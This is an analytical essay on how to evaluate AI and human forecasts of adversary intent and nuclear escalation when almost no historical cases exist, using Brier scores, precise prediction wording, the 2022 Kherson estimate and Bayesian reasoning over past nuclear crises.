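# Testing predictions of adversary intent and nuclear escalation without historical cases

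## What these predictions are and why they are hard to test

In a nuclear crisis, a leader has to judge what the adversary wants and what it will do next, usually quickly and with poor information. Intelligence analysts and military staffs have long supplied these judgments. AI systems can now produce them too, as written assessments or as single probabilities, and governments and research institutes are working out how far to let them do so. A *decision-support tool* gives a leader or staff assessments or options but does not make the decision. The predictions discussed here concern *escalation*, the movement of a conflict across thresholds that the parties regard as significant, such as a nuclear alert or the first use of a nuclear weapon.

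People normally judge a forecaster by comparing predictions with what happened. This mostly doesn't work for nuclear escalation, because the United States used two nuclear weapons against Japan in 1945, no state has used one in war since, and only a handful of later crises came close. Anyone evaluating a forecasting tool in this area must therefore rely largely on indirect evidence, and must be clear about what the tool predicts before choosing that evidence.

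### Two predictions in one crisis

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in dispute over a strait. B's aircraft have sunk one of A's frigates. Two days later, satellites show B's mobile missile launchers leaving their garrisons, and A's leader must decide by evening whether to hit the airfield that the aircraft flew from. The staff's decision-support tool makes two predictions. One is that B will escalate, with a 70% chance that it puts its nuclear forces on higher alert within a week and a 5% chance that it uses a nuclear weapon. The other is that the conflict will stay limited if A strikes the airfield with conventional missiles, with a 90% chance that B answers with conventional weapons or not at all.

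The warning can push the leader either way. One adviser reads it as a reason to destroy the launchers before they disperse, another as a reason to call B's capital and offer terms, and the number doesn't show which of them is right. The reassurance favors the strike because it removes the main objection to it. After two briefings, the 90% has probably become "they'll keep it limited", and the other 10%, which includes nuclear use, is no longer mentioned.

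They also differ in logic. The reassurance is a *conditional forecast*, the probability of one event given that another has happened or that someone takes a certain action. If A holds its fire, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. In autumn 2022, American officials made such a forecast about what Russia would do if its front around Kherson collapsed. The warning also depends on what A does next, though it looks unconditional. Suppose A offers terms and B withdraws the launchers. B's leaders may have meant to use a weapon and changed their minds, or they may have moved the launchers only because they feared an attack. The withdrawal is consistent with both explanations. An *intent estimate*, a judgment of what an adversary wants or plans, is therefore different from a forecast of what it will do, even when a tool prints both in the same sentence.

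### What exists, and what people have proposed

Many uses of AI in and around nuclear forces are documented, but very few involve predictions like those in the invented crisis. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports in its 2026 yearbook that AI now clearly contributes to many systems for nuclear command, control and communications. SIPRI assumes that AI's main role is in support work such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, not in crisis decision support. It can only assume this because every nuclear-armed state keeps these systems secret.

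*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) compares official documents with technical, media and industry reports. The AI functions it covers include missile guidance and early-warning radars in China, missile production and "threat pattern evaluation" in India, and diagnostics, maintenance and stockpile management in the United States. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" for the Pentagon, which is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

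Official statements go further than the documented systems. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes this statement and Cotton's promise to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing a president's decision. It also quotes the defence act for fiscal year 2025, in which Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that execution requires positive human action. These commitments guard against a machine acting by itself, but they do not make the estimate that a human passes up the chain of command more accurate.

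Some tools outside the nuclear field do try to anticipate adversaries. The CIA has built a chatbot that lets its analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, to supplement the profiles they use to predict behaviour. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, quotes the agency's technology chief on how quickly and cheaply the chatbot went into service, but gives no figures on whether the virtual leaders behave like the real ones. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint study by the Special Competitive Studies Project in Washington and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, cites two more tools, both of which dealt with conventional attacks. The US military's Raven Sentry predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, according to the study, and a system from the company Rhombus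 Power "reportedly" predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The proposals come much closer to the invented crisis. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation wants the Pentagon to build a model of Chinese decision-making that includes profiles of individual leaders, assumed objectives, and each side's forces and stakes. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, first published by RealClearDefense, Peters (2026) imagines asking such a model what would follow if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The answer might be a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on bases in Guam and Japan, 20% of no response, 10% of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and 2% of a nuclear strike on Hawaii. Peters invented these figures to illustrate the form of an answer, but they still show how closely the two predictions are linked. The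 same list could be read as reassurance, because it gives an 88% chance that China stays below nuclear use, or as a warning, because it gives a 12% chance of a nuclear attack on American territory. Peters would also have commanders use the model after a Chinese nuclear strike, to find the reply most likely to end the war. The model would be one input among others.

Other plans are less specific. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay from the London defence institute RUSI, describes a possible set of specialised models, including one that maps escalation ladders and another that models the adversary's perceptions. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data on possible threats. Balakrishnan and colleagues propose that Britain and the United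 States first collect conflict data to a common standard, then run a suite of models and have analysts compare the outputs. Only after that would the two countries attempt one integrated simulation, which would run thousands of times to show how conflicts might break out.

### How to test a forecaster in the ordinary way

The usual test needs many forecasts with known outcomes. For example, a forecaster might answer ten questions such as "Will this country call up reservists before the end of the month?", giving five of them a probability of 20% and the other five 80%. By the end of the month, all ten outcomes are known.

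| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | (4 × 0.04) + (1 × 0.64) = 0.80 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | (4 × 0.04) + (1 × 0.64) = 0.80 |

This forecaster has perfect *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. One in five of the 20% events happened, and so did four in five of the 80% events. The last column is used to compute the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Here the score is 1.60 divided by 10, or 0.16. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

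A forecaster who said 50% for all ten events would also be calibrated, since five of them happened, but would have a Brier score of 0.25. The Brier score reflects how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration alone does not measure. A forecaster who said 0% and 100% in place of 20% and 80% would be completely wrong twice and score 0.20, so overconfidence also worsens the score.

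Ten forecasts can illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few to judge a forecaster, and serious tests use hundreds of questions. If one more of the events forecast at 20% had happened, the frequency in that row would have risen from 20% to 40%.

A score of this kind is one part of *validation*, which means establishing how well a model represents the real world for a stated use. A model validated for one use may not be valid for another. Agahi separates detecting a missile launch from deciding whether the launch is a genuine threat, which takes political and military context. Engineers can check detection software against recorded launches, but they learn nothing from this about how well the software can judge the other side's intent.

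### What the nuclear case lacks

In a public debate in January 2025, Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons, pointed out that self-driving cars still crash after training on abundant data from real roads. He then asked what the training data for nuclear war would be. The answer was "Thankfully, we don't have one", according to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*.

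The shortage of cases also makes accuracy scores misleading. A forecaster who had said "0% chance of nuclear use" in every crisis since 1945 would have a perfect Brier score of 0, but would give no warning of a crisis that did lead to nuclear use. One who had said 5% every time would have a slightly worse score of 0.0025, but might have judged the risk better. Even ordinary conflict is thinly recorded. Balakrishnan and colleagues would like data on tens of thousands of conflict and instability events, but found that most repositories hold a few dozen data points. With enough money, somebody might collect data on that many coups and border clashes, but nobody can do so for nuclear use.

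A track record is also a guide to future performance only if future cases resemble past ones. Balakrishnan and colleagues contrast geopolitics with weather forecasting, where even a rare event such as a cyclone is an extension of the ordinary storms forecasters know well. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, Messmer (2025) names the gap between peacetime data and crisis data as a key obstacle, because each nuclear crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the states in it, and a system trained on other crises may misinterpret the signals. Scharre concluded that a tool could predict well for years of peace, earn its operators' trust, and then fail in the first real crisis because that crisis resembled nothing that came before. The tool's good record would then have done harm by leading people to stop checking its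 predictions.

Leaders' intentions also stay hidden, even after the event. Leaders deceive, and sometimes they have not yet made up their minds. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe their intentions as sometimes impulsive or opportunistic, and hard to deduce even from good classified intelligence. Messmer retells the best-known example of someone having to guess an adversary's intentions. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system signalled that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, knew that the system was new, and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight for missiles. Petrov was right, but half of his reasoning was a guess about what an American first strike would look like, and nobody could have checked that guess beforehand.

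### The disagreement over using them

People who argue about these tools often have different tools in mind. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who took the other side in Scharre's debate, pointed out that an intercontinental missile takes at most half an hour to arrive, so software that sorts sensor data faster gives the president more time to think. Messmer, who is wary of AI in nuclear decisions, accepts that benefit for early warning. But this argument only supports using software to process data quickly, not to predict what China or Russia will do next.

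Peters argues that if AI models can predict an adversary's response better than humans can, it is irresponsible not to use them. Peters does not say how anyone would establish that they can, though few people would dispute the rest of the argument. Balakrishnan and colleagues are more cautious. In April 2025 they found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, and some of the experts they interviewed doubted that one ever would. They saw more promise in narrower tasks, such as tracking indicators of risk, which analysts could do without knowing when a conflict will start, or laying out possible outcomes immediately after a shock.

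Scharre's objection combines a shortage of data to learn from with a shortage of outcomes to test predictions against. Scharre said in January 2025 that AI systems are "terrible at adapting to novelty", but models have improved a great deal since. A capable model might reason about an adversary from its doctrine, speeches and past conduct, much as an analyst does, without data from a nuclear war. The first part of the objection has therefore weakened and may weaken further. Better models do not provide more outcomes to test against, however, so an excellent forecaster of nuclear use would still have much the same track record as a merely fluent one.

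Generative tools, which write scenarios and options in finished prose, may also blur prediction and action. Planners have usually kept forecasts, which state how likely something is, apart from scenario exercises, which imagine unlikely events so that nobody is caught unprepared. A tool that describes B's launch in vivid detail and then ranks A's options does both at once. Staff may then treat an imagined path as a finding and the top-ranked option as the necessary response. If A disperses its missiles as a result, B will notice and may move closer to the launch the tool described. SIPRI (2025) warns that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, fears that pictures assembled from many sources "may create false confidence" in what leaders believe. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting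 Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* repeats his warning.

The opposite effect is also possible. Balakrishnan and colleagues expect generative AI to help analysts test hypotheses because it is less prone to their biases. For example, a staff convinced that B is preparing to attack could ask the tool for three innocent reasons why B might move a launcher. Which effect is stronger depends on the people using the tool, so testing the tool alone cannot settle the question.

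But human advisers have no nuclear wars to learn from either. Scharre replies that humans can respond flexibly to new conditions. Perhaps they can, but hardly anyone has been tested in such conditions, and Petrov is only one man. It makes little sense to reject a tool for lacking a certainty that no adviser could offer. A fair comparison would put the same questions to the tool, to the advisers, and to the advisers working with the tool. It would measure who does better on questions with known outcomes, where AI forecasters already have scores, and examine how each goes wrong. Advisers do have one advantage, because a leader can question them and weigh their answers against years of acquaintance. The workings of a neural network, as Messmer notes, are hard to explain and do not always repeat. This is a reason to think advisers are easier to check, but not that they are right more often.

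## State the prediction so that it can turn out wrong

In the crisis over the strait, A's staff tell their leader that B "will probably keep its response limited". Suppose A strikes the airfield, and B replies by sinking two more ships and shelling a port for a month. The staff could say they were right because B used no nuclear weapon, but a critic could say they were wrong, since they never defined "limited". Anyone who wants to score a forecaster has to settle what such terms mean before the outcome is known.

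A testable prediction specifies who will act, what they will do, how far the action must go to count, by when, under what condition, and who will decide whether it happened. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a report for the US government, similarly recommends that risk analysts define the outcomes, set a time horizon, and show which earlier events and decisions each probability depends on. It also recommends starting from the decision that the analysis will inform. A's leader is deciding whether to hit an airfield tonight, so even a well-worded forecast about the next ten years would be of little use.

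### The parts of a testable claim

A prediction needs to specify whose actions count as B's. If B's aircraft sinks the frigate, the pilot may have fired without orders. The simplest rule counts anything done by forces under B's command, whether or not B's president ordered it. Under that rule, a forecaster who read the president correctly can still lose points because a colonel acted recklessly.

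The event is harder to define, because even nuclear "use" has no agreed meaning. A state might explode a weapon over the open sea to frighten its adversary without killing anyone. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), which asked workshop participants how likely a crisis was to cross a series of thresholds, counted any detonation outside a state's own territory as use. This puts a Russian test above the Kara Sea, in the Arctic, in the same class as a strike on Kyiv, which the study acknowledges is unsatisfactory. The alternative is to separate tests, demonstrations and attacks, but those categories depend on the state's purpose. In one of the study's hypothetical cases, a state sets off a small weapon high above international waters and calls it a test, but there is no test equipment, and the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the adversary's warships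 nearby. To classify that explosion, a judge would have to know the state's intent, which is what the forecaster was supposed to estimate.

A leader needs to know which kind of detonation to expect. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst in Washington, says in Bloomberg Government's *Preventing Nuclear ‘Armageddon’ Hinges on US Policy of Ambiguity* that a demonstration shot that killed nobody would probably not draw the same response as a weapon fired at Ukrainian troops or cities. One solution is to ask two questions, one about any detonation outside B's territory and one about any detonation that kills someone. A judge can answer both without knowing B's purpose.

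When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin declared a "special regime" for its nuclear forces. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service found that the units' tasks and operating patterns did not change. A forecast that Russia would "raise its nuclear alert" was therefore right only if an announcement counts as raising it.

"Limited" is even vaguer, because it can refer to yield, targets or duration. One low-yield warhead fired at a warship is limited in yield and target, but it is nuclear use. Three months of conventional missile attacks on A's ports would stay below the nuclear threshold, but would be hard to call limited. The two sides may also disagree about whether a strike is limited. Washington would not have seen a Russian nuclear strike as limited in October 2022, even if Moscow had planned it that way. That month the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin,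 told the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, that there was "no scale of nuclear weapons that we could overlook", according to ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*.

Without a time limit, the prediction "B will escalate" can never be proved wrong, because B might still do it later. The Carnegie Endowment study set no fixed period, and when participants asked, the organisers told them to consider the whole duration of the crisis. Nuclear specialists found this natural because they expected a war to move fast, and some said a one-year limit would hardly have changed their estimates. Specialist forecasters expected events to move more slowly and said such a limit would have lowered theirs. Two people can therefore give the same probability even if they expect the war to move at different speeds.

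The condition needs to be defined as precisely as the event. "If A strikes the airfield" leaves unclear whether two missiles count as a strike, and whether the forecast still applies if A also attacks B's ships. More detail removes such doubts, but the National Academies point out that every added detail makes a scenario less likely. The forecast can't be scored if its condition is never met.

Finally, someone has to decide whether the predicted event happened. On 15 November 2022, during a Russian missile attack on Ukraine's power grid, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and early reports suggested that it was Russian. A day later Poland's president said that it had very probably come from Ukraine's air defences. Bugos (2022), in *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says*, recounts that Washington and NATO backed this finding and Ukraine rejected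 it. A forecast that Russian missiles would hit NATO territory that month would have looked right for a day, even though the explosion was in a NATO country and investigators could reach the site. An alert or a movement of warheads is harder to verify, because often only intelligence agencies can see it, and their own forecasts may be the ones under test. The forecaster and the evaluator should therefore agree beforehand on a judge, on the evidence that counts, and on what to do if the evidence is inconclusive.

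### Intent and action

These rules work for predictions of actions. Estimates of intent are harder to test. A state may intend to escalate and then back down, which makes a correct estimate of hostile intent look like a false alarm. It may also escalate without meaning to, which makes a correct estimate of peaceful intent look wrong. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, notes that leaders may not know how hard they will push once their first plan fails, and that the top people in one government may want different things.

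Events sometimes show whether a prediction was right. Before the 2022 invasion, American intelligence concluded that Russia intended to invade Ukraine, while senior French and German officials thought an invasion would do Russia too much harm for it to go ahead. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service reportedly told the director of the CIA that it "was not going to happen". Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, attributes some of these errors to mirror-imaging, in which analysts assume that an adversary weighs the consequences as they would. The invasion proved the Americans right. If Putin had called it off the night before, the same estimate, based on the same evidence, would probably have been judged a false alarm.

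To test an intent estimate without waiting for the final act, an analyst has to say what signs the intention should produce. Perkovich suggests nine questions for judging how grave a nuclear threat is. Four concern words and circumstances:

- Did the leader who can order a launch make or endorse the statement?
- Does it contain a clear demand?
- Do the state's losses already meet its declared criteria for nuclear use?
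- Does it need to act at once to escape the danger or to pre-empt a nuclear attack?

The other five concern physical moves:

- Is the move secret?
- Is it exceptionally hard to detect?
- Is it rare?
- Does it involve nuclear weapons?
- Does it fit an attack better than an effort to protect the state's own forces?

The threat is more serious the more often the answer is yes. Analysts can use questions like these to turn "B intends to use a nuclear weapon" into a claim that satellites might confirm or contradict, such as "B will move warheads out of central storage within five days".

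But the new claim is not about intent. States raise the readiness of their nuclear forces to prepare a launch, to impress an adversary, or to protect the weapons from a first strike. Perkovich judges that most past moves that looked like launch preparation were meant to impress or protect. In March 2022 President Emmanuel Macron sent two more nuclear-armed submarines to join the one that France always has on patrol. The order was unannounced and unprecedented, and it involved nuclear weapons, so the answer to three of the five questions about physical moves is yes. Yet Perkovich considers it a show of resolve that Macron wanted Russia to notice. A forecaster could have predicted the sailing and scored well without knowing why Macron ordered it.

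Signs can also be missing when the intention is real. A state that means to strike has good reason to hide its preparations or deceive its adversary, and missiles already on operational duty can be launched within minutes without any preparation. A test based on visible signs may therefore mostly measure how well a tool predicts gestures rather than intent. The test is more useful when rival explanations lead to different forecasts. If B moved its launchers out of fear, they should be more likely to return once A publicly rules out attacking them. If B is preparing to fire, the launchers should stay out and B should send warheads to them. The staff can write down both forecasts before A's leader makes the statement.

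### The Kherson estimate

The best-known probability of this kind comes from autumn 2022. Ukrainian forces had just broken through in the Kharkiv region and were advancing on the southern city of Kherson, where about 30,000 Russian troops risked being cut off. On 21 September Putin said that Russia would use every weapon it had to defend its territory, and added, "This is not a bluff." Later that month an intelligence assessment reached Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser.

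The assessment became public two years later in *War*, a book by the American journalist Bob Woodward. According to Woodward's *Excerpts From 'War'*, the estimated chance that Russia would use a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon had risen from around 5% to 10% and then to "a coin flip". Accounts of this estimate do not all describe the same forecast. The others include CBS News' interview with Woodward, *Bob Woodward on "War"*; the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' article on Russian strategy, *Why Russia is more likely to go nuclear in Ukraine if it's winning* (2024); and a summary of research by the German political scientist Ulrich Kühn (2026), in *What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis*.

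| Account | Chance | Event | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment, quoting the book | 50% | Putin orders tactical nuclear use | Ukrainian forces encircle Russian troops in Kherson |
| ABC News | 50% | Putin uses tactical nuclear weapons | Ukrainian forces surround 30,000 troops in Kherson |
| CBS News | 50% | Putin resorts to nuclear weapons | The Russian retreat turns into a rout |
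| Perkovich | Up to 50% | Russia uses nuclear weapons on Ukrainian targets | Russian lines fail dramatically and control of Crimea is in doubt |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | 50% | Russian nuclear use in autumn 2022 | None |
| Kühn | 50% or higher | Russian nuclear use | None |

A judge would have trouble scoring this prediction. For example, Russia could lose 30,000 men at Kherson while its hold on Crimea remained secure, or Putin could give an order that nobody carried out. Only the Bulletin's version has a time limit, and that limit is loose. The US government has not published the assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was more precise than the retellings.

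Dropping the condition changes the number most. Suppose, for illustration, that Ukraine had a 20% chance of encircling the troops, and that the chance of nuclear use without an encirclement was 1%. The overall chance of nuclear use is then (0.20 × 0.50) + (0.80 × 0.01), or about 11%. A reader who hears only "50%" would think nuclear use almost five times as likely as it is. If the earlier figures were overall chances and the last one was conditional, part of the rise from 5% to 50% may reflect that difference rather than greater danger.

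In the CBS News interview, Woodward attributes the estimate to "the intelligence community". An anonymous American official told ABC News that intelligence at the time pointed to a greater risk of nuclear use, but the story does not say whether the official confirmed the 50% figure. A separate analysis by the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of the US agencies, reached the press in early November. According to the analysis, senior Russian officials had discussed using tactical nuclear weapons. Putin had taken no part in the discussions, and American officials disagreed on whether they showed any intent, according to Bugos. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also said repeatedly that they saw no signs of imminent use. That is compatible with the 50% estimate, since an encirclement could have been very dangerous even if no warhead had yet moved. Perkovich rates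 the episode as the only serious Russian nuclear threat of the war up to the end of 2024, but that rating rests partly on assumed preparations, since no details of Russian preparations are public.

The estimate still mattered. Sullivan often saw "false precision" in intelligence figures but could not dismiss this one, according to Outlook's *All the President's Men* (2025), another extract from the book. Biden told Sullivan to contact the Russians, and warned Putin of "catastrophic consequences". Austin called Shoigu, and Biden asked China's president, Xi Jinping, to warn Putin too. In public, Biden spoke of nuclear "Armageddon". Officials described this as a deliberate message, according to NewsNation's *Biden’s ‘Armageddon’ talk edges beyond bounds of US intel* (2022). The fear outlasted the battle, and in early 2025 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, gave it as one reason Washington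 was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons. He said that even a rise "from 5 to 15 per cent" would be extremely serious.

In November 2022 Russia withdrew its troops from Kherson before Ukraine could surround them, so the condition was never met and the forecast is void. Even if Ukraine had surrounded them, we would not have learned much more, because a forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. We would need many such encirclements to judge the forecast.

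### Untried options and heeded warnings

Void forecasts are unavoidable when a leader is choosing between options. Suppose A's tool estimates a 5% chance of nuclear use if A strikes the airfield and a 1% chance if A offers terms. The case for offering terms rests on the difference between these figures, which nobody can observe because A can take only one course. Medical researchers handle this problem by choosing at random which patients receive a treatment, but no government will choose at random whether to bomb an airfield.

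In 2022 American planners produced a set of such forecasts. A team set up by Sullivan had written a playbook of responses to Russian nuclear use. According to Woodward, military leaders then matched each response, from a warning shot to a conventional strike inside Russia, with the Russian reaction they expected. Russia used no nuclear weapon, so none of these forecasts could be scored. If it had used one, Biden would have picked one response, and only the forecasts for that response could have turned out right or wrong.

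The scores that do accumulate are also a biased sample. Leaders mostly choose options that the tool rates as safe, so they soon find out when it has been too optimistic. If it wrongly rates an option as very dangerous, nobody tries the option and the error goes undetected. Past cases do not fully correct this bias, because states tend to strike when they already expect a weak reply. The frequency of mild replies after past strikes may therefore be a poor guide to what would follow if A struck a prepared opponent now.

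A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose one tool gives a 50% chance of nuclear use, the leader acts on the warning, and no nuclear use follows. That tool's Brier score is a hundred times worse than that of a tool that gave 5% and was ignored, though the first tool's warning may have averted a war. A warning can also cause what it predicts, if A's precautions alarm B.

Kherson may be a case where a warning worked. In The Japan Times (2023), officials attributed the easing of tension to a steadier front line, China's warnings, better contact between Washington and Moscow, and the work of international nuclear inspectors in Ukraine. These may all have helped, and so may the Russian withdrawal itself. Interfax-Ukraine's *USA forces AFU to allow 30,000-strong Russian group to quietly retreat* (2025) relays a claim, from a Telegram post about Woodward's book, that Washington pressed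 Ukraine to let the Russians leave. This is weak evidence, but if the claim is true, the forecast helped prevent the condition it depended on.

It is also possible that Putin would never have used the weapon. William Burns, then director of the CIA, later spoke of a "genuine risk". *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (Desyatnikov, 2026) quotes him but concludes that Russia's threats were hollow. *The Fall Crisis of 2022* (Kühn, 2025) reviews the main theories of why states refrain from using nuclear weapons and finds that, without verifiable evidence, each can partly explain what happened.

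A forecaster can defend any false alarm as a warning that worked, so they have to commit to a prediction beforehand. In September 2022, an analyst could have written "50% chance of nuclear use if Ukraine encircles the Russian troops and we do nothing, 20% if it encircles them after we and China have warned Putin". If the encirclement had happened, the forecast for the course the government took could have been scored. The predicted 30-percentage-point benefit of the warnings would have remained untested, because the government could take only one of the two courses.

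### One vague reassurance, rewritten

The sentence from A's staff, "the adversary will probably keep its response limited", can now become four forecasts that share the same terms. They apply only if A hits the airfield with conventional missiles before midnight tomorrow, and they cover every force under B's command for 14 days after the first impact. They still apply if A attacks again in that time, because the leader also needs to know how a longer exchange would go. Three analysts who had no part in building the tool will judge the outcomes a month later, using satellite images, seismic records and casualty reports. If they cannot agree on an outcome, they will record it as unresolved.

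| Sense of "limited" | Forecast if A strikes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | B detonates no nuclear weapon outside its own territory | 95% |
| Targets | B attacks nothing on A's mainland | 80% |
| Harm | B's attacks kill fewer than 100 people | 75% |
| Duration | B makes no attack after the seventh day | 70% |

The probabilities are invented, but they show that "probably limited" may have been too strong a claim. If the staff meant limited in all four senses, the chance cannot be higher than 70%, the lowest figure in the table. If the four outcomes were independent, it would be about 40% (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70). They are probably related, since a B that spares the mainland is also likely to kill fewer people, so the chance should fall between the two.

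Suppose that A strikes, and B fires missiles at a naval base on A's mainland, kills 40 people and stops on the third day. The forecast about targets fails and the other three come true. The squared differences are 0.0025, 0.64, 0.0625 and 0.09, which gives a Brier score of about 0.20. The staff can't claim to have been right about everything, and their critics can see which forecast was wrong. The four outcomes belong to one crisis and tend to be correlated, so they amount to little more than one test.

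## Work out what the nuclear record can show

A's staff can get more than one test by adding crises that nuclear-armed states have faced. The war of 1945 helps little because Japan could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and every later crisis between nuclear-armed states ended without nuclear use. How much a forecaster can learn from those outcomes depends on the number of crises, which scholars count differently.

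### How many crises there have been

The International Crisis Behavior Project, an academic dataset, covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021. Few of them set two nuclear-armed states against each other. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) uses the dataset to study those that did and lists 20, from the Korean War in 1950 to the stand-off that followed an attack on India's parliament in December 2001.

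More crises have occurred since Kroenig's list ended. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* lists militarised crises between India and Pakistan in 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of conventional military threats between nuclear powers, includes a confrontation between the United States and North Korea in 2013 and the war in Ukraine. Adding these six brings the total to 26. But *Threading the Needle* counts only ten crises, because it requires that one side made a demand and backed it with the threat of a limited conventional victory. That rule excludes Korea, Suez and the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995.

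Other scholars count different events. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, collected military threats meant to make an adversary change the status quo, whether or not the state making the threat had nuclear weapons. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book, gives the total as 210 between 1918 and 2001. Andrew Bennett, in a chapter of Scouras's *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, counts 12 cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously contemplated using them or might have considered it, and 13 close calls with an accidental or unauthorised detonation.

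Even scholars who agree on a rule disagree about how to apply it. In *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) re-examined Kroenig's data and objected to three of the pairings of states. The data list France as a nuclear-armed party to the Berlin crisis of 1961 but give it zero warheads that year. They include Israel in the Six-Day War of 1967, although the director of the CIA told the National Security Council that May that there were no nuclear weapons in the area. They also list the United States as the Soviet Union's opponent in the Congo in 1964, although it only helped Belgian troops with a rescue mission.

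The boundary between one crisis and the next can also be unclear. In 2007 the International Crisis Behavior Project had single provisional entries for the nuclear disputes with North Korea and Iran, and noted that each "probably includes several crises". Splitting a long dispute into four crises adds three more cases without nuclear use, which makes nuclear use look rarer even though the events are the same. The project also revises old entries, and did so again for *Version 16* (2025) after a review of its coding.

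### What a run of crises without nuclear use can rule out

For now, we assume that the chance of nuclear use, *p*, is the same in every crisis and that no crisis affects another. One crisis then passes without nuclear use with probability 1 − *p*, and 20 in a row do so with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>. This is about 5% if *p* is 14%, and lower if *p* is higher, so statisticians call 14% the 95% upper limit. Dividing 3 by the number of crises gives nearly the same answer (3/20 is 15%).

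The limit means that if *p* were 14% or more, a record this clean would occur at most one time in 20. That is different from a 95% probability that *p* is below 14%.

Analysts can use Bayesian methods to get a best estimate, rather than an upper limit, from a record with no events. These methods start from a *prior*, a set of beliefs held before seeing the data, and revise it. The National Academies point to them for cases where frequencies are lacking. Two priors are popular with people who want to assume as little as possible. The uniform prior treats every value of *p* from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and after *n* crises without nuclear use it gives an average estimate of 1/(*n* + 2). The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on values near 0 and 100%, and gives 0.5/(*n* + 1).

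| Crises without nuclear use | 95% upper limit | Average, uniform prior | Average, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 14% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 6% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

With 20 crises, one of these estimates is almost twice the other, only because of a technical choice that most users would never notice. Neither prior is really uninformative, because both start from an average of 50%, and hardly anyone has ever believed that half of all nuclear crises end in nuclear use. If an analyst instead starts from 1%, and holds that belief about as firmly as if it came from 100 earlier crises, the estimate after the 20 crises is 1/120, or 0.8%. Half a century of history has barely changed the estimate, which still mostly reflects the analyst's starting opinion.

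The record can more easily show that a tool's estimates are too high than that they are too low. If a tool had given an average probability of 20% across Kroenig's crises, we would have expected about four nuclear uses. The chance of seeing none would have been about 1%, so we could reject the tool with some confidence. But if a tool gave 0.01% every time and the true chance was 3%, nobody could prove from these crises that the tool's figure was too low.

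### How little each new crisis adds

Suppose two forecasters look at the same crisis. One gives nuclear use a 5% chance and the other gives it 50%, and no nuclear use follows. The first forecaster gave this outcome a 95% chance and the second gave it 50%, so the outcome favours the first by a *likelihood ratio* of 95 to 50, or 1.9 to 1. Someone who thought the two equally credible beforehand should now put about two-thirds of their confidence in the first, which is a modest change given that the second thought nuclear use was as likely as not.

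If the crises are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. After 20 crises without nuclear use, the evidence favors a forecaster who says 5% every time over one who says 50% every time by more than 300,000 to 1. But nobody seriously gives 50% in every crisis, and the Kherson forecast is void, so it doesn't change the combined ratio.

The disagreements that matter are between lower forecasts, such as 1% and 5% per crisis. One crisis without nuclear use favours the 1% forecast by 0.99 to 0.95, or about 1.04 to 1. After 20 such crises, the ratio is only 2.3 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1, a common standard for fairly strong evidence, would take about 73 crises. Kroenig's 20 crises began over a span of 52 years, and at that rate 73 would take about 190 years.

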